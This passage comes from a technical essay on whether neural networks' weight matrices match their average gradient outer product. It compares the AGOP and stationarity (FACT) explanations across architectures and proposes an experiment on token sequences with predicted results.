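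Hierarchical targets may pose a stronger obstacle. Dandi and colleagues consider hidden features that are polynomials of degree $q$ in the input, and a label that depends on a quadratic combination of them. They prove that an ordinary kernel machine needs at least about $d^{2q}$ examples to predict better than chance. They expect, but have not proved, that Deep RFM misses the hidden features below the same threshold. Neural LoFi needs only about $d^{q+\epsilon}$ examples, where $d^{\epsilon}$ is the number of hidden features. With $d = 100$, $q = 2$ and ten hidden features, the thresholds are about 100 million and 100,000 examples.

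If trained networks learn such features from far fewer than $d^{2q}$ examples, a layer-by-layer kernel method based on the AGOP would be a poor model of how they learn them, even if their final $W^\top W$ matches their own AGOP. Neither theorem covers shared weights. A convolutional version would have to count positions as well as images, and patches from one image are not independent examples.

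## What agreement or disagreement between architectures would show

Two networks can compute the same function, depend on the same input directions, have the same feature matrix $W^\top W$ in a layer, arrange their hidden units in the same way, or have learned by the same process. Most published comparisons measure only one or two of these, and a match on one guarantees little about the others. (The worked examples and predicted figures in this section follow from formulas in the named papers. They do not come from published experiments.)

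### Five levels of agreement

Two networks that give the same output for every possible input have the same AGOP on the same data. In practice, researchers compare outputs on a finite test set, where close agreement doesn't guarantee similar gradients, as Tansley and colleagues showed with their rapidly oscillating target. They also point out that similar AGOPs don't guarantee similar outputs, since adding a large constant to a good predictor makes every prediction wrong but leaves its AGOP unchanged.

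Networks with the same AGOP can still have different feature matrices. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network solve a given task. They could arrange the hidden layer's representations of the training items in the shape of an elephant without changing any output.

Requiring the smallest total squared weights removes most of this freedom. If the target map has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, then $W^\top W = VSV^\top$ and the AGOP is $VS^2V^\top$, so the ansatz holds with exponent 1/2. But whether it holds depends on what training keeps small. Suppose the network must copy two uncorrelated inputs, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other, and training minimizes hidden activity and output weights instead of all the weights. Then $W^\top W \propto \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$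 while the AGOP is the identity, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.77.

Two networks can share a feature matrix $W^\top W$ and still have different hidden units, because $(RW)^\top RW = W^\top W$ for any rotation $R$. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that a dense rotation can spread two independent computations over every neuron while their subspaces remain distinct. A neuron-by-neuron comparison of the original and rotated networks would show a large difference, even though $W^\top W$ is the same for both.

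Agreement between hidden layers is strong evidence about what information two networks keep. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), it guarantees similarity on every task derived from the input, whereas networks that are similar on one task may discard different information irrelevant to that task. But agreement is weak evidence about how the networks learned, since RFMs reached nearly identical matrices on sparse parity whether they used the AGOP or FACT.

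### Same gradients, different hidden layers

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, train two-layer ReLU networks on a linear target, $y = \beta\theta^\top x$, where $\theta$ has unit length. All networks that fit the target exactly compute the same function, so they have the same expected gradient outer product, $\beta^2\theta\theta^\top$.

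The hidden neurons can nevertheless point in many directions. With two neurons, one has to point along $\theta$ and the other along $-\theta$. With four or more, opposite neurons can form pairs whose nonlinear parts cancel, since $\max(t,0) - \max(-t,0) = t$. Two such pairs, tilted by an angle $\gamma$ to either side of $\theta$, add up to a multiple of $\theta^\top x$. If each neuron's input and output weights have equal size, then in the plane of the two pairs

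$$W^\top W \propto \begin{pmatrix}\cos^2\gamma & 0\\ 0 & \sin^2\gamma\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G \propto \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Tilt $\gamma$ | Cosine similarity of $W^\top W$ and $G$ | Total squared weights, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 60° | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 5.76 |

Changing the exponent does not change these similarities, because $G$ has rank one. At 60 degrees, the first layer amplifies an irrelevant direction more than the relevant one, but the network still makes no errors.

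Without weight decay, all these solutions are stationary points, so a network that starts at one stays there. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent from sufficiently small weights still brings every neuron close to $\theta$ or $-\theta$. While the output is tiny, the error almost equals the label. Averaged over Gaussian inputs, the label pulls each neuron's input weights along $\theta$ or $-\theta$, whichever way the neuron currently points. The component along $\theta$ or $-\theta$ grows exponentially while the perpendicular part stays near its initial size. In one run with 1,000 neurons, the largest angle first fell below 0.05 radians at step 3,540, but the loss did not fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

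Aligned solutions with the same $W^\top W$ can still differ in whether a few neurons contribute most of it or many neurons share it. The initial weights determine each neuron's share. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and actual shares was at least 0.948 at each width tested (4, 16 and 64 neurons).

The aligned solutions also have the smallest weights, so weight decay would favour them too. We therefore could not tell from the final weights alone whether training from small initial weights or weight decay had selected them. The theorem covers only linear targets and networks without weight sharing, and alignment is easier when the target has a single relevant direction than it would be on images or text.

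### When architectures disagree

If a fully connected network reaches a feature correlation of 0.95 and a transformer trained on the same data reaches 0.60, there are at least five possible explanations for the difference.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched input space | Recompute both AGOPs for the vector that $W$ multiplies, along one path and in the same units | The gap closes without retraining |
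| Different optimizer or weight decay | Train both architectures under both recipes | The gap follows the recipe |
| Incomplete convergence | Continue training and track the gradient of the penalized loss | The gap shrinks as that gradient shrinks |
| Different symmetry | Give both networks the same symmetry, or remove weight sharing from one | The gap closes when the symmetries match |
| Different mechanism | Match everything above, then compare rival formulas for $W^\top W$ | The gap remains and another formula predicts the weights better |

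The input space comes first because checking it requires no new training. The optimizer is harder to rule out as a cause of disagreement. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* uses an idealized version of Muon that makes all the nonzero singular values of each weight update equal, so strong and weak gradient directions get steps of the same size. In a student network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, and a target with eight relevant directions, by the paper's formula only about 16% of each update's squared size falls in the relevant directions, even if the update separates them cleanly from the rest. This may help explain why those directions held a much smaller share of the squared weights than of the AGOP. A transformer trained with Muon could therefore differ from a convolutional network trained with ordinary gradient descent for reasons unrelated to attention.

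A flat loss curve is poor evidence of convergence. In 29 of the 33 target configurations in the same paper, the alignment of the least-aligned relevant direction was still rising in the second half of training, while the loss only oscillated around a plateau. With an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the size of $\lambda W + \nabla_W\mathcal{L}$ relative to $\lambda W$ is a better measure because it is zero at a stationary point. The symmetry of the FACT matrix is another check.

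Symmetry can cause a disagreement that training cannot remove. Suppose a convolutional network with a one-pixel-wide filter learns the target $4x_1$ on a row of three pixels. The filter treats all three pixels alike, so the layer's whole-image $W^\top W$ is proportional to the identity, and a later layer has to select $x_1$. The whole-image AGOP is $\mathrm{diag}(16, 0, 0)$, and its cosine similarity with $W^\top W$ is 0.58. A locally connected network, which has separate weights at each position, could select $x_1$ in its first layer. If its similarity matched that of the fully connected network, weight sharing would explain the gap.

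Showing that a different mechanism is at work requires positive evidence as well as the failure of the other explanations. Neural LoFi, the label-weighted averaging rule of Dandi and colleagues, is one candidate because it makes its own prediction for each layer's directions. Dandi and colleagues also justify the rule without relying on small initial weights. They argue that averaging the gradient over the data suppresses a complicated interaction unless it still correlates with the label after simpler correlations are removed. One could compute both the AGOP's and Neural LoFi's directions in the transformer and see which better predict the change in its weights.

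### Agreement that means little

Two architectures sometimes agree because the task requires it, as when both find the relevant inputs of a sparse parity. A good control is an algorithm that learns features by a deliberately different rule. If it finds the same matrix, the match can't show which rule produced the matrix. Modular addition is more informative than parity by this test, because the two kinds of recursive feature machine (RFM) learned different matrices on it.

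The other source of uninformative agreement is that $W$ appears in both $W^\top W$ and the AGOP, $G = W^\top K W$. Randomizing the eigenvectors of $K$ estimates the effect of this shared factor. In a first layer, a more direct control is to compare one network's $W^\top W$ with the AGOP of a second network trained separately on the same data, because the second network's AGOP doesn't contain the first network's $W$. The 2022 comparison between trained networks and RFMs on face images was of this kind. Its high correlations are better evidence of similar first-layer features than a network's correlation with its own AGOP, but they don't rule out that the task forced the match. The control is harder to use in deeper layers, where two networks' hidden coordinates have no natural correspondence.

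### Two readings of the AGOP

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues treat the AGOP as a general mechanism of feature learning. In their view, networks amplify an input direction because their output is sensitive to it, and architecture affects only how the matrices are written. The breadth of the measurements and the success of RFMs support this view. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) also credits Radhakrishnan and colleagues with finding a high correlation between the matrices throughout training.

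However, RFMs don't always perform as well as neural networks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to close this gap on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. Such a gap is evidence against treating the basic RFM as a full model of how networks learn, but it would not refute the ansatz, which concerns a network's own weights and gradients.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues treat the AGOP's success as a by-product of stationarity. When training with weight decay converges, $W^\top W$ must equal FACT, and the AGOP usually resembles FACT. For kernel machines on modular addition, the factors that distinguish the two formulas were nearly proportional across 1,000 sampled pairs of examples ($R^2 = 0.987$). Boix-Adsera and colleagues suggest that an RFM driven by the AGOP is also, in effect, a method for minimizing the loss plus a penalty on the weights.

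Belkin co-wrote both the *Science* paper and the FACT paper, so the two readings don't come from rival groups. The stationarity reading has firmer mathematical support, but it explains little about earlier training, when FACT's correlation with the weights is low. It also can't explain the alignment that Tsikouras and colleagues proved, because their networks have no weight decay, so every exact fit is stationary. Their proof doesn't use the AGOP as a cause either. It fits better with the view of Beaglehole and colleagues that the match is a structural property of gradient descent, whose updates align with the network's sensitivities from the start.

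If the AGOP is a general mechanism, $W^\top W$ should match a power of the AGOP in every layer of an untested architecture that learns features, well before convergence and with or without weight decay. If stationarity is responsible for the match, $W^\top W$ should match FACT exactly in every such layer once training with an L2 penalty has converged, and the AGOP should match only when the data make it resemble FACT.

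The predictions directly conflict only for a converged network on data for which FACT and the AGOP differ. Before convergence or without weight decay, the stationarity reading makes no definite prediction, so a mismatch there would not support FACT, though a match would support the general mechanism.

### A proposed experiment

The design proposed below adapts Boix-Adsera and colleagues' counterexample to sequences, so that the data change the AGOP while the function to be learned stays the same.

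Each example has eight tokens, and each token is a list of four numbers. The label is the sum over tokens of

$$0.1\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 .$$

In the varied dataset, each number is chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2. In the repetitive dataset, 999 in 1,000 tokens are $(1,1,0,0)$ and the rest are random. The table gives the share of each matrix's trace that comes from $x_1$ and $x_2$ in a network that computes the label exactly. The last row is for a network with one hidden layer of units that square their input.

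| Matrix | Varied data | Repetitive data |
|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 1% | 86% |
| AGOP to the power 1/2 | 7% | 65% |
| AGOP to the power 1/3 | 16% | 56% |
| $W^\top W$ with the smallest possible weights | 18% | 18% |

As in the original counterexample, repetition moves the AGOP towards $x_1$ and $x_2$ but leaves the smallest weights unchanged. With exponent 1/3, the ansatz nearly fits the varied data but fails badly on the repetitive data.

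The four matched networks start with the same kind of layer, in which 64 units multiply each token by $W$ and square the result. The fully connected network has a separate copy of $W$ for each position, while the other three share one $W$ across positions and combine the positions by convolution, attention or recurrence. None has normalization layers. The input space for all four is the four raw numbers, and a token affects the output only through $W$, so no other path needs to be excluded. Adding a little random noise to every token and recalculating the labels to match would determine the slopes between the whole numbers.

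All four networks use stochastic gradient descent with the same initial $W$ in each of 20 runs. Half the runs have an L2 penalty of 0.0001 in the loss, and these continue until the gradient of the penalized loss is close to zero. The baselines are the correlation before training, the correlation after randomizing the eigenvectors of $K$, and two kernel machines that sum over tokens, one updated with the AGOP and the other with FACT. The experimenter chooses the exponent for each architecture on the varied data and keeps it for the repetitive data.

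To intervene, the experimenter multiplies some units' input weights by a constant $c$ halfway through training and divides their outgoing weights by $c^2$. The output and the AGOP stay the same, but $W^\top W$ changes. This should be done in the runs with weight decay, because without decay, gradient descent in small steps preserves the difference between each unit's squared input weights and twice its squared outgoing weights, so the layer could not fully recover under either reading.

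| Measurement | If the AGOP is a general mechanism | If stationarity explains its success |
|---|---|---|
| Share on $x_1$ and $x_2$ at convergence, with decay | Much higher on repetitive data in all four networks | Given by FACT; about 18% on both datasets in the simplest network |
| Midway through training | $W^\top W$ already matches the chosen power of the AGOP | No definite value |
| Without weight decay | Much higher on repetitive data | No definite value |
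| After the intervention, with decay | Returns to the AGOP's share | Returns to FACT's share |

FACT has to hold at a true stationary point, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues have shown that the AGOP can fail there in a two-layer fully connected network. The results from other architectures and from earlier in training are uncertain. In deeper networks the smallest weights need not give 18%, so the comparison should use the measured FACT matrix.

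A third possibility is that the share stays near 18% on both datasets even without weight decay. Small initial weights could produce this, because gradient descent then keeps each unit's input and outgoing weights in a nearly fixed proportion. That result would count against both readings and favour the training path as the explanation. Repeating the runs with larger initial weights would test that explanation.

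Ordinary datasets are not this repetitive, so the experiment should also vary the proportion of common tokens from zero to 99.9%. If the AGOP predicted the weights until common tokens made up 90% of the data, the ansatz would remain a useful approximation, whatever its cause. If the prediction failed at 20%, the high correlations between the AGOP and the weights on images and text would need another explanation.
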